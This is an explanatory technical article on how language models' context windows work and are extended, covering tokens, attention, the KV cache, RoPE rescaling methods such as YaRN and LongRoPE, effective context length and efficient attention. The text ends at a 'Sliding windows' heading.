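# Extending the context of language models, and whether accuracy and coherence hold up

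## What is a context window, and what would it mean for one to work?

A large language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next piece, picking one, adding it to the end, and repeating the computation on the longer text. Its context window is the largest amount of text, input and output together, that it can handle in one request. Text outside the window has no influence on the answer, except through what the model learned in training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a window of about three pages. The leading models of late 2026 have windows of well over a thousand pages, enough for a large codebase or several novels. The size of the window does not determine whether a model stays accurate and coherent over that much text.

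### Tokens

The pieces of text are called tokens. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that a token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. In English, a token is roughly four characters, according to *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026), or about three quarters of a word.

These averages vary, so window sizes in tokens are only roughly comparable between models. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens, and different models use different tokenizers. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compared tokenizers and found that two models with the same advertised limit can hold different amounts of text, and that the amount also depends on the kind of text. The guide site AI Toolbox, citing Anthropic's documentation, puts recent Claude models at only 0.555 words per token. At that rate, a million tokens hold 555,000 words rather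 than 750,000.

### Attention

To predict the next token, the model has to draw on the earlier ones. Nearly all current models do this with attention, the central operation of the transformer, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the key of every token so far, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. For token *i*, with query *q*, keys *k*, values *v* and *d* numbers in each key:

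$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The dot product *q · k* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, so it is large when the query and key point in the same direction. The fraction on the right is the softmax function, which converts any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The usual shorthand for all tokens at once is softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*, with the scores for later tokens excluded.

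Suppose the text is three tokens, "The cat slept", and each key has four numbers. The query of "slept" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and each value is a single number to keep the sum short.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1 |
| cat | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 10 |
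| slept | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 4 |

The weighted sum of the values is about 7.7. Two thirds of the weight went to "cat", so the model's representation of "slept" now carries information about who slept. A real model runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel and stacks them in dozens of layers. After the last layer, it converts the result for the final token into probabilities for the next token.

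The formula sets no maximum length, because the sum can run over any number of tokens. The practical limits come from how the model represents positions, the lengths it was trained on, and the amount of computation required, since doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the number of query-key scores.

### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

A model processes a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole input in parallel. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token attends to everything before it. Because a token never attends to later ones, its keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the model can compute them once and store them in the KV cache. Without this cache, the model would have to process the entire text again for every token it wrote.

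Raschka gives the cache's size in memory as 2*BLTHd*ₕ*b* bytes, where *B* is the number of requests running together, *L* the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *H* the number of key-value heads, *d*ₕ the numbers per head and *b* the bytes per number. The 2 stands for keys and values. A hypothetical model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number would need about 246 kilobytes per token, or about 246 gigabytes for a single user with a million tokens.

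The cache also explains why the window counts both input and output. Each token the model writes takes the next position in the sequence and adds its keys and values to the cache, as an input token does. In Raschka's example, an application with a window of 8,192 tokens that reserves 1,500 for the answer has 6,692 left for everything else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, made up of up to 922,000 tokens of input and up to 128,000 of output.

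According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the limit covers the developer's instructions, all earlier messages, documents, images, tool results, tool descriptions and the reasoning the model writes before its answer. A chat seems to have a memory only because the application sends the earlier turns again with each new message.

### From 2,048 tokens to millions

GPT-3 could process about 2,048 tokens, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes, and GPT-3.5 had a window of 4,096, according to the commentator Martin Alderson. Windows then grew very fast for about a year. The software developer Simon Willison recorded 200,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 in December 2023 and, ten weeks later, a million for a limited preview of Google's Gemini 1.5. OpenAI reached a million with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and Anthropic offered the same size for Claude Sonnet 4 that August.

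Since then the common maximum has hardly changed. In March 2026 Willison (2026) wrote that windows had not grown much in two years and generally topped out at around a million tokens, although the models had improved dramatically. The maximum was still about a million in December. Anthropic's strongest public model has a million-token window, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. So does M4, from the Chinese company MiniMax, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (December 4, 2026).

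A few developers advertise more. Meta claimed 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025. The company Subquadratic offers 4 million (*Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*, 2026), and the start-up Mirendil (2026) says its coding model Fern holds up to 10 million, enough for days of work by an AI agent. The largest figure is older than these. The Decoder reported a context of 100 million tokens for LTM-2-mini, a model from the start-up Magic.

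Estimates of how many pages a million tokens fill vary. Artificial Analysis gives about 1,500 A4 pages in 12-point Arial, and Alderson gives 1,000 to 2,000. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with 500 pages or more, which would make a million tokens at least 2,500 pages. For Gemini 1.5, Google equated a million tokens with 700,000 words, or around seven novels. The Decoder's report equates Magic's 100 million tokens with 10 million lines of code, so a million tokens would hold about 100,000 lines. *You don't need long context* (2026) compares current windows with well-known books and finds that the windows are now much longer than many of them.

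### Four things that "supports a million tokens" can mean

Developers do not present a large window as a guarantee of good performance. Anthropic warns in its documentation that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows. This decline is called context rot, a term from a comment on the forum Hacker News that Willison picked up in June 2025. Mai and Attia (2025) write in *HELM Long Context* that "support for long inputs does not equate to strong long context capabilities." Saying that a model "supports" long inputs can mean at least four different claims, and evidence for a modest one is often mistaken for evidence of a stronger one.

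The most modest claim is that the system accepts the request, and even this depends on who runs the model. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) records that Llama 4 Scout was designed for 10 million tokens but launched with a limit of 131,000 on Cloudflare's service and 3.5 million on Amazon's Bedrock. A system can also accept a request without an error message and still not process the whole input. In January 2025 Willison used Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, to send a codebase of 63,014 tokens to a Qwen model with an advertised window of a million. The answer described only the last file. The usage report showed 2,048 input tokens, which was Ollama's default limit, and Ollama had dropped the rest without warning. Anthropic's interface, by contrast, rejects an input that exceeds the window, and on recent models it reports when an answer has reached the limit.

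A stronger claim is that the model can find a fact anywhere in the input. The usual check is the needle test, in which a tester hides a sentence in long filler text and asks the model for it. This is the easiest test of a long window, since the question usually repeats the wording of the hidden sentence and nothing else in the text resembles it. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a set of thirteen synthetic tasks, made the test harder by adding distractors, sentences of the same form that answer a different question. Yi-34B, which has a 200,000-token window, was almost perfect on the plain test but lost about 40 points at 256,000 tokens when distractors filled the whole text.

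Combining many facts is harder still. In one RULER task, the input contains statements such as "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" scattered through filler, and the model must list every variable that has the value 12345. In another, it must report the most frequent words in a long list, so almost every part of the input matters. Summaries, audits and legal reviews are much more like these tasks than like the needle test. On *CorpusQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions over whole document collections, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80 at 128,000 tokens and 51 at a million.

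Finally, "supports" may suggest that the model can write at great length and stay consistent. Anthropic and OpenAI both cap a single response at 128,000 tokens, so a million-token window doesn't mean a million-token answer, but the cap still allows a full-length novel. At that length, a character's age has to agree between chapters, and a program has to call each function the way it was defined 50,000 tokens earlier. The model attends to its own earlier output just as it attends to the input, so an early mistake becomes part of the context for everything after it. Tests with short answers don't measure this consistency. Subquadratic reports that its Savant model scores 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens, which is evidence about finding and combining facts, but RULER's answers are only a few words or numbers long.

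### Effective context length

The effective context length is more useful than the advertised, or nominal, length. It is the longest input at which a model still meets a stated accuracy on a stated task. Both the accuracy and the task must be specified, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model's chance of finding one fact falls slowly with input length, as in the middle column below. Suppose also that a second task requires twenty such facts, that missing one makes the answer wrong, and that misses are independent. The model's accuracy on the second task is then its single-fact accuracy raised to the twentieth power.

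| Input length (tokens) | Finds one fact | Finds all twenty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 99.8% | 96% |
| 32,000 | 99.5% | 90% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 82% |
| 512,000 | 98% | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 96% | 44% |

At a threshold of 90%, the same model has an effective length of a million tokens for one fact and 32,000 for twenty. At 80%, the length for twenty facts rises to 128,000. At 97%, the length for one fact falls to 512,000, and the length for twenty is below the shortest in the table. Real misses are not independent, so real curves will have other shapes, but effective length will still depend on the task and the threshold.

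RULER, which popularized the comparison of claimed and effective length, used a fixed threshold of 85.6%, the average score of a small older model, Llama 2 7B, on inputs of 4,000 tokens. By that standard, GPT-4, with a window of 128,000 tokens, and GLM4, with a window of a million, both had an effective length of 64,000. These models are long out of date, but the results show how much effective length can depend on the threshold. A version of Llama 3 70B that the company Gradient had extended to a million tokens scored 85.4% at 32,000 tokens, just below the threshold, so its effective length was 16,000. With a threshold of 80%, it would have been 64,000.

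A fixed threshold also mixes up two things, how good a model is in general and how much it loses as the input grows. *100-LongBench* (2025) proposes to separate them by dividing the change in score by the model's score on short inputs:

$$LC_l=\frac{S_l-\text{Base}}{\text{Base}}$$

Here *S*ₗ is the score at length *l*, and Base is the average score on short inputs. This correction can also mislead, because it can favor a model that scores lower at every length. In RULER's results, with scores at 4,000 tokens as the base, LWM, a 7B model with a million-token window, falls from 82.3 to 65.0 at 128,000 tokens, a loss of 21%. Llama 3.1 70B falls from 96.5 to 66.6, a loss of 31%, but scores higher than LWM at every length tested.

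## How can a model read positions it was never trained on?

A model trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens has never compared tokens 10,000 apart. The attention formula still returns a score for them, but the score can be meaningless. Developers usually solve this by changing how the trained model encodes positions and then training it a little more on longer text.

### Why attention needs positions

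The attention formula contains no term for word order. "Did the dog bite the man?" and "Did the man bite the dog?" contain the same words, so in the first layer they have the same keys and values. The query of the question mark therefore gives each word the same weight in both questions, and the weighted sum is the same. The model has to get information about order from somewhere else.

The first transformers added a position vector to each token's representation. When the model learns these vectors, its context has a hard limit, because a table with 2,048 rows has no vector for token 2,049. Later designs encoded the distance between tokens, which suits language because an adjective relates to its noun in the same way on page 1 and page 300. RoPE, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the most widely used of these designs.

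### How RoPE encodes distance

RoPE rotates the query and key vectors. It splits a vector of *d* numbers into *d*/2 pairs, and each pair can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. For a token at position *m*, RoPE turns the arrow of pair *i* by the angle *mθᵢ*, where

$$\theta_i=b^{-2i/d},\qquad i=0,1,\dots,\tfrac{d}{2}-1$$

The constant *b*, called the base, is 10,000 in the original design. Pair 0 turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly.

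The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Rotation leaves the lengths alone. If a query at position *m* turns by *mθᵢ* and a key at position *n* turns by *nθᵢ*, the angle between them changes by (*m* − *n*)*θᵢ*. Writing *φᵢ* for the angle before any rotation and adding up the pairs gives

$$q\cdot k=\sum_{i=0}^{d/2-1}|q_i|\,|k_i|\cos\big(\varphi_i+(m-n)\theta_i\big)$$

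The attention score depends on the two tokens' positions, *m* and *n*, only through the distance *m* − *n*, so tokens at positions 7 and 4 get the same score as tokens with the same contents at positions 1,007 and 1,004.

The pairs work somewhat like the hands of a clock. Fast pairs separate neighboring tokens but soon repeat themselves, and slow pairs tell a distance of 500 from one of 3,000. Pair *i* needs 2π/*θᵢ* tokens for a full turn. For *d* = 128, *b* = 10,000 and a training length of 4,096:

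| Pair | Tokens per full turn | Turns within 4,096 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 |
| 16 | 63 | 65 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 |
| 45 | 4,080 | 1.004 |
| 46 | 4,712 | 0.87 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 0.075 |

During training, pairs 0 to 45 rotate through every angle, but the other 18 never complete a full turn. The slowest reaches only 27 degrees. At a distance of 32,768 tokens it would reach 217 degrees, an angle it never reached in training.

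Running a model beyond its trained window severely damages its predictions. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that perplexity rose above 1,000, about the level of an untrained model, when Meta's first LLaMA models ran on text longer than their 2,048-token window. Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. A value of 7 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. A model asked a question at position 3,000 could not answer it even from evidence 100 tokens earlier, at position 2,900.

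Their explanation is that the sum above, which adds many cosines, can take almost any shape, and training controls that shape only up to the trained distance. When Chen and colleagues fitted such a curve to random points between −1 and 1 over distances up to 2,048, it rose above 8,000 at longer distances. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so one very high score for a distant token can take nearly all the weight away from a useful token nearby.

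Simply continuing to train on longer text fixes this very slowly. After 10,000 weight updates on sequences of 8,192 tokens, the 7B model's effective window had grown from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

### Position interpolation

The remedy that Chen and colleagues proposed, position interpolation, is to squeeze the new positions into the old range. For a model with training length *L* and target length *L′*, it replaces position *m* by

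$$m'=m\cdot\frac{L}{L'}=\frac{m}{s},\qquad s=\frac{L'}{L}$$

With *L* = 4,096 and *L′* = 32,768, the scale factor *s* is 8, so token 32,768 gets the angles that token 4,096 used to have. Positions can now be fractions such as 0.125, which works because a rotation can be by any angle. The attention score varies smoothly with distance, so it can't be far off between two distances where training has kept it reasonable. The worst-case bound on the error there is about 600 times smaller than the bound for unseen distances.

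The method needed only 1,000 steps of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to extend the context windows of LLaMA 7B and 13B from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens. On a set of books, the 7B version's perplexity fell from 7.23 with 2,048 tokens of context to 6.77 with 32,768, so the extra text helped prediction. The models also passed a passkey test, a needle test in which the hidden fact is a random five-digit number, over the whole new window. The passing standard was lenient, since a distance counted as covered if the model got the number right in at least 20% of attempts.

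Squeezing positions makes the model less accurate on short text. Neighboring tokens in the example now differ by 7 degrees in the fastest pair, down from 57, which makes their order harder to tell. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a short passage, the 7B model scored 76.1 before the extension, 73.2 when extended to 8,192 tokens and 64.7 when extended to 32,768. Scores on other short tests fell less, by about two to six points at 32,768 tokens.

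### Raising the base

Fast pairs do not need squeezing at all, since they have already been through every angle. In 2023 a Reddit user, bloc97, proposed slowing each pair by a different amount, which takes only a larger base:

$$b'=b\cdot s^{\,d/(d-2)}$$

Pair 0 turns by one radian per token under any base, so changing the base doesn't affect it. The exponent makes the slowest pair turn exactly *s* times more slowly, as in position interpolation, and the pairs in between slow down by factors that rise smoothly from 1 to *s*. For the eightfold extension in the example, the base rises from 10,000 to about 82,700. The method became known as "NTK-aware" scaling, after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of what is hard for neural networks to learn.

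This works to some extent without any fine-tuning, usually up to about four times the old length. Its weakness lies in the middle. Pair 46 slows by a factor of only 4.6, so at a distance of 32,768 it makes 1.5 turns, when training took it through 0.87. Some unseen angles remain. A later formula chooses the base so that every pair that never finished a turn slows by at least *s*:

$$b'\ge b^{\,\log_{L/2\pi}(L'/2\pi)}$$

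In the example, this gives about 192,000. Developers have often chosen bases well above such minimums. Meta's Code Llama used 1,000,000, and *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes raising the base from 50,000 to 1,000,000 when the training length increased from 4,000 tokens to 32,000. The 32,000-token stage took about 9% of all training steps, far more than a brief fine-tuning, and half of its data was still shorter than 4,096 tokens.

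Using a larger base still noticeably hurts performance on short text, though less than uniform squeezing does. In *LongRoPE2*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended Phi3-mini, Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter model, from 2,048 tokens to 128,000. With the larger base and 10 billion tokens of further training, the model lost 4.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

### YaRN

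YaRN makes the different treatment of fast and slow pairs explicit. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, count the turns *r* that each pair makes within the training length and set its new speed by that number:

$$\theta_i'=(1-\gamma)\frac{\theta_i}{s}+\gamma\,\theta_i,\qquad \gamma=\begin{cases}0 & r<1\\ \dfrac{r-1}{31} & 1\le r\le 32\\ 1 & r>32\end{cases}$$

A pair with more than 32 turns keeps its speed, and a pair with less than one turn slows by the full factor *s*. A pair between these limits gets a blend of the two speeds. The limits 1 and 32 come from experiments with Llama models. In the running example, 21 pairs keep their speed, 25 get a blend and 18 slow eightfold. The table compares how much each method slows five of the pairs.

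| Pair | Position interpolation | Larger base (NTK-aware) | YaRN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 32 | 8 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 46 | 8 | 4.6 | 8 |
| 63 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

YaRN's second part is an attention temperature. A longer input gives softmax more tokens to share the weight among, so the weights tend to spread out. YaRN sharpens them again by dividing every score by a number *t* below one:

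$$a=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k}{t\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \sqrt{1/t}=0.1\ln s+1$$

For *s* = 8, this formula multiplies the scores by about 1.46. Peng and colleagues tried many temperatures on LLaMA models and fitted a curve to the ones that gave the lowest perplexity, so the formula is a rule of thumb, though it carries over fairly well. It requires no extra computation, because a program can include the factor in the rotations.

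Fine-tuning Llama 2 for 400 steps on segments of 64,000 tokens extended its context window from 4,096 tokens to 64,000. Another 200 steps on segments of the same length extended it to 128,000, twice the length of anything in the fine-tuning data. The 7B and 13B versions then averaged 99.4% on passkey tests up to 128,000 tokens. On MMLU, the 7B model's score fell from 43.8 to 41.7 and the 13B model's from 55.8 to 51.9.

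One comparison extended the context of the older LLaMA 7B sixteenfold, with 400 training steps for each method, and tested YaRN's frequency treatment with and without the temperature. The original model scored 35.7 on MMLU. Position interpolation reduced this to 25.9, hardly better than guessing among four answers, and the larger base reduced it to 27.7. The frequency treatment alone scored 32.7, while full YaRN, which adds the temperature, scored 30.0. The temperature improved perplexity on long text but seems to have lowered accuracy on short questions.

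One way to avoid the short-text loss is to let *s* grow with the input, so that the model uses its original rotations until the text passes the old limit. But changing *s* also changes the rotation of every earlier key, so the program has to store unrotated keys in the KV cache and reapply the rotation whenever *s* changes.

### Searching for the scaling factors

YaRN's boundaries are human choices, and a search might find better ones. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongRoPE*, gave every pair its own factor *λᵢ*, and also let the first *n̂* tokens keep their original angles, since models tend to give those tokens a lot of attention:

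$$\text{angle}_i(n)=\begin{cases}n\,\theta_i & n<\hat n\\ n\,\theta_i/\lambda_i & n\ge\hat n\end{cases}$$

Even for a fourfold extension, there are about 10¹⁶⁷ combinations of factors, too many to test individually. An evolutionary search starts from the factors used by position interpolation, the larger base and YaRN. It changes and recombines them at random, measures the model's perplexity on a few long books with each new set, and keeps the sets with the lowest perplexity. The factors may never decrease from a faster-rotating pair to a slower one, which removes most of the bad candidates.

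Training directly on two million tokens would have been too expensive, and few texts are that long. Ding and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 2 for 400 steps at 128,000 tokens and 600 at 256,000, then ran a second search for scaling factors that extended the window eightfold without further training. The window reached 2,048,000 tokens, 500 times the original, and passkey accuracy stayed at 90% or more throughout. Performance on short text fell, although a separate search had found gentler factors for inputs under 8,000 tokens. The model's MMLU score dropped from 46.6 to 39.6, while a version fine-tuned only at 128,000 tokens scored 43.4.

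### Why low perplexity can hide a failure to retrieve

LongRoPE's search chose its factors by perplexity, and most early papers on longer windows used the same measure as their main evidence. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over all tokens. A model can predict most tokens from the last few sentences, so failing to use earlier text may barely raise its perplexity. Suppose that 999 tokens in 1,000 depend only on nearby text, with a perplexity of 6, and that the remaining one repeats a name or number from far back. A model that retrieves the distant fact gives that token a probability of 0.9, and one that cannot gives it 0.001. The overall perplexity is 5.99 for the first model and 6.03 for the second, a difference of less than 1%.

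*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) shows that if RoPE's base is too small for the intended length, a model can keep its perplexity low yet lose the ability to retrieve information from far back, which the paper calls "superficial long context capability." Avoiding unseen angles is therefore not enough to make a long window work. The base must also be large enough, and the paper derives a minimum for each context length.

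Perplexity can also mislead in the other direction. Peng and colleagues found that Code Llama 13B predicted text less well beyond 100,000 tokens but still retrieved passkeys at 128,000. In one of the Mistral models that Ding and colleagues extended, perplexity rose from 6.6 at 8,000 tokens to 12.8 at two million, but the model retrieved every passkey up to 1.8 million.

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Cracks in the Foundation*. They trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on identical data, varying a few details of the architecture, and extended all their context windows to 64,000 tokens in the same way, with a larger RoPE base and training on 10 billion more tokens. On HELMET, a benchmark that includes question answering, ranking and learning from examples, scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The loss at the end of the extension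 explained only 6% of this variation. The loss before the extension explained 29%, still too little to choose an architecture by. A variant of perplexity that counts only tokens whose prediction requires distant text tracked the benchmark scores closely, so the ordinary loss is a poor guide because it also averages in tokens that can be predicted from nearby text.

### LongRoPE2

Shang and colleagues therefore changed the search. They put a "needle" at the start of long book extracts, asked the model for it at the end, and measured perplexity only on the answer tokens. Phi3-mini scored 58.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens with factors chosen this way, compared with 50.2 with factors chosen by ordinary perplexity.

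Slowing a dimension pair's rotation by exactly *s*, the factor by which the context window is extended, should bring every angle back into the trained range, yet slightly larger factors worked better in practice. LongRoPE2 hypothesizes that earlier factors were too small because real text rarely connects tokens 2,000 or 8,000 apart, so the slower pairs get little useful training at their largest angles, and their well-trained range is narrower than the arithmetic suggests. In LLaMA3-8B, which has a window of 8,192 tokens, the pairs that need full slowing should begin at pair 35 by that arithmetic, but the paper's search found that they begin at pair 30.

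A simple check supports this. Moving YaRN's boundary to the position the search found, with the same further training, raised LLaMA3-8B's RULER score at 128,000 tokens from 49.4 to 71.5. The same change raised Phi3-mini's score by only five points, so the boundary does not explain everything.

LongRoPE2 also changes the training. The model trains on short texts with the original rotations and on long texts with the new ones, and when in use, it switches between them based on input length. Without this mixed training, Phi3-mini scored 3.5 points lower on MMLU and did slightly worse on long inputs too. The table shows LLaMA3-8B after each method extended it to 128,000 tokens, using 10 billion tokens of further training. The last column averages five short tests, on which the original model averaged 56.5.

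| Method | RULER at 4,000 | RULER at 64,000 | RULER at 128,000 | Short tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YaRN | 91.9 | 62.5 | 49.4 | 52.1 |
| Larger base | 94.4 | 79.3 | 73.2 | 54.0 |
| LongRoPE | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.4 | 54.6 |
| LongRoPE2 | 94.6 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 55.7 |

Shang and colleagues call this an effective length of 128,000 tokens. By RULER's own threshold of 85.6, the effective length is 64,000, and the model barely meets the threshold there. The ranking also reverses the YaRN paper's, in which YaRN beat the larger base. The two papers used different models and different formulas for the new base, and the YaRN paper relied mostly on perplexity and passkey tests. Since RULER is harder, the newer ranking is probably a better guide to performance on long inputs, though it comes from the developers of the winning method.

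### Doing without rotations

Other designs avoid unseen angles because they have no angles. ALiBi, which Ofir Press, Noah Smith and Mike Lewis published in 2022, subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance:

$$\text{score}(m,n)=\frac{q_m\cdot k_n}{\sqrt d}-c\,(m-n)$$

ALiBi gives each head its own fixed slope *c*, and with eight heads the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256. The penalty follows the same straight line at a distance of 10,000 as at 1,000, so attention scores don't grow out of control, and a model can run on longer text than it trained on with steady perplexity. But the penalty also makes distant text hard to use. Even in the head with the gentlest slope, a token 10,000 places back has 39 subtracted from its score, which softmax turns into a factor of about 10⁻¹⁷. Only an enormous dot product could offset that, so the model keeps its perplexity low largely by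 ignoring distant text. ALiBi also has to be used from the start of training, and Chen and colleagues noted that this made it little help for the many existing models built on RoPE.

A model can even work without position encoding, because each token attends only to itself and earlier ones. A head that spreads its weight evenly gives the first token a weight of 1 at position 1, 1/10 at position 10 and 1/1,000 at position 1,000, and later layers can compute the position from that weight. Such models still have a length limit. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) extracted the position signals these models learn and found that, beyond the context window, the signals also fall outside their trained range and the attention pattern collapses. Stretching the signals over the longer input, much as position interpolation stretches angles, extended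 the window without further training.

Meta combined the two kinds of layer in Llama 4 in 2025. Three out of every four layers use RoPE and attend only within blocks of 8,192 tokens, so they never have to encode a longer distance. Every fourth layer has no position encoding and attends to the whole input, with a temperature that sharpens attention as the input gets longer. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on up to 256,000 tokens and relied on this design for the advertised 10 million, about 40 times the training length.

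DroPE, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented in December 2025, removes a model's position encoding after pretraining. The researchers argue that RoPE speeds up early learning but ties the finished model to the distances it was trained on. They trained models with RoPE as usual, removed it, and then trained briefly at the original length so that the models could adjust. The models could then handle longer inputs without training on long text. DroPE therefore assumes that the position signals a model forms by itself extend to longer inputs better than RoPE's rotations do. This is not obvious, because models without position encoding fail beyond their context windows.

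### What open models use

Most open models keep RoPE and rescale it. According to Bertsch and colleagues, developers usually change the position encoding late in a model's development, then continue pretraining on longer text. Microsoft used LongRoPE for the 128,000-token versions of Phi-3, according to Ding and colleagues' conference slides. DeepSeek-V3 reached 128,000 tokens with YaRN in two short stages. Alibaba's Qwen3 combines both main ideas, using a RoPE base of 1,000,000 for training at 32,000 tokens and YaRN to extend the context fourfold when the model is in use.

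The result depends on more than the rescaling formula. Bertsch and colleagues compared 26 models that all had the same RoPE adjustment, and the differences between them came from choices that seem to have little to do with position. How the models normalize their internal numbers had the largest single effect. Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, normalizes queries and keys, and replacing its scheme with Llama 3's raised the score on the HELMET benchmark by six points. Fewer key-value heads, attention limited to nearby tokens in some layers, and shorter pretraining sequences each did some harm, and much more in combination. Even after 50 billion tokens of long-context training, the worst architecture scored below what the Llama 3 design reached after one billion.

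## How is attention over a million tokens made affordable, and what does that cost in accuracy?

A model that can represent a million positions still has to compute attention over them. Full, or dense, attention compares every token with every earlier one and stores the keys and values of them all. Some methods do this computation more efficiently without changing the result, while others compute or store less, which can make the model less accurate.

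### How the cost grows

In prefill, each token is compared with its own key and the key of every earlier token, so *N* tokens require *N*(*N* + 1)/2 comparisons per head, or about *N*²/2. That is about 500,000 comparisons for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million.

Each comparison takes about 2*d* operations for the dot product and 2*d* more to add the weighted value, where *d* is the number of entries per head. With *H* query heads, one layer therefore takes about 2*HdN*² operations. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as its baseline. The rest of the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so its operation count grows only in proportion to *N*. The table gives operation counts, in quadrillions, for a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, 64 query heads and 128 entries per head.

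| Input length (tokens) | Attention | Rest of the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 13 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,311 | 140 |

Attention is a minor cost at 10,000 tokens, and at a million it costs nine times as much as everything else together.

In decoding, each new token needs only *N* comparisons, but the KV cache is large and slow to read. If the same model has 8 key-value heads and uses 2 bytes per number, the cache formula from the first section gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 328 gigabytes for a million tokens. The model's parameters take up only 140 gigabytes at the same precision, and all users can share them, while each user needs a separate cache. The chips must also read the whole cache to generate each token. With a combined memory speed of 8 terabytes per second, each read takes 41 milliseconds, which limits the model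 to about 24 tokens per second for that user.

### Exact attention with less memory

A direct implementation of attention writes the full table of scores to the chip's main memory and reads it back to apply softmax. For one head and a million tokens, the table has a trillion entries and takes up 2 terabytes. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, never stores this table. It loads keys and values in blocks small enough for the fast memory next to the processor. For each query, it keeps two running totals: the sum of the exponentials of the scores, and the sum of the values weighted by those exponentials.

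The three-token example from the first section shows why this works. The exponentials for "The", "cat" and "slept" were 1.00, 7.39 and 2.72, and the values were 1, 10 and 4. A first block with "The" and "cat" gives totals of 8.39 and 74.9. Adding a second block with "slept" raises them to 11.11 and 85.8. Dividing 85.8 by 11.11 gives 7.7, the same answer as before.

*SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* (Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues) describes FlashAttention as the standard way to compute full attention. Its memory use grows in proportion to input length, but the number of operations still grows quadratically.

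Ring attention, introduced by Hao Liu and colleagues in 2023, uses the same running totals to spread one long text over several devices. With eight devices and a million tokens, each device holds the queries, keys and values of 125,000 tokens. It computes attention within its own part, passes its keys and values to the next device in a ring, and updates its totals using the ones it receives. After eight rounds, every query has been compared with every key it needs. Each device needs an eighth of the memory, but the total computation is the same. Ramirez and colleagues used ring attention to train on sequences of more than 2 million tokens.

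Sharing key-value heads shrinks the cache itself. In the original transformer, every query head had its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads use the same ones. The example model has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads. Without sharing, its cache for a million tokens would be eight times as large, at 2.6 terabytes. Each query still attends to every earlier token, so the number of attention scores doesn't change. But the model has fewer distinct keys to match against, and Bertsch and colleagues compared 26 architectures and found that this does some harm on long inputs.

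### Compressed keys and values

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, changes the model more deeply. From each token's representation *h*, the model computes a short list of numbers *c*, called the latent vector, and derives the keys and values of all heads from it:

$$c=W_D\,h,\qquad k=W_K\,c,\qquad v=W_V\,c$$

The cache holds only *c*. The model doesn't need to rebuild the keys. Because *q* · (*W*ₖ*c*) equals (*W*ₖᵀ*q*) · *c*, it can transform the query once and compare it with the stored latent vectors. RoPE would break this shortcut because it rotates each key by a different angle, so DeepSeek's design keeps a small separate part of the key for position.

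In the example, each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token. A latent vector of 512 numbers would reduce the cache from 328 gigabytes to 82. The compression discards any information that doesn't fit into the latent vector, but the model trains with this limit and can adapt to it. Ramirez and colleagues note that latent attention does not reduce the quadratic work of prefill.

### Sliding windows

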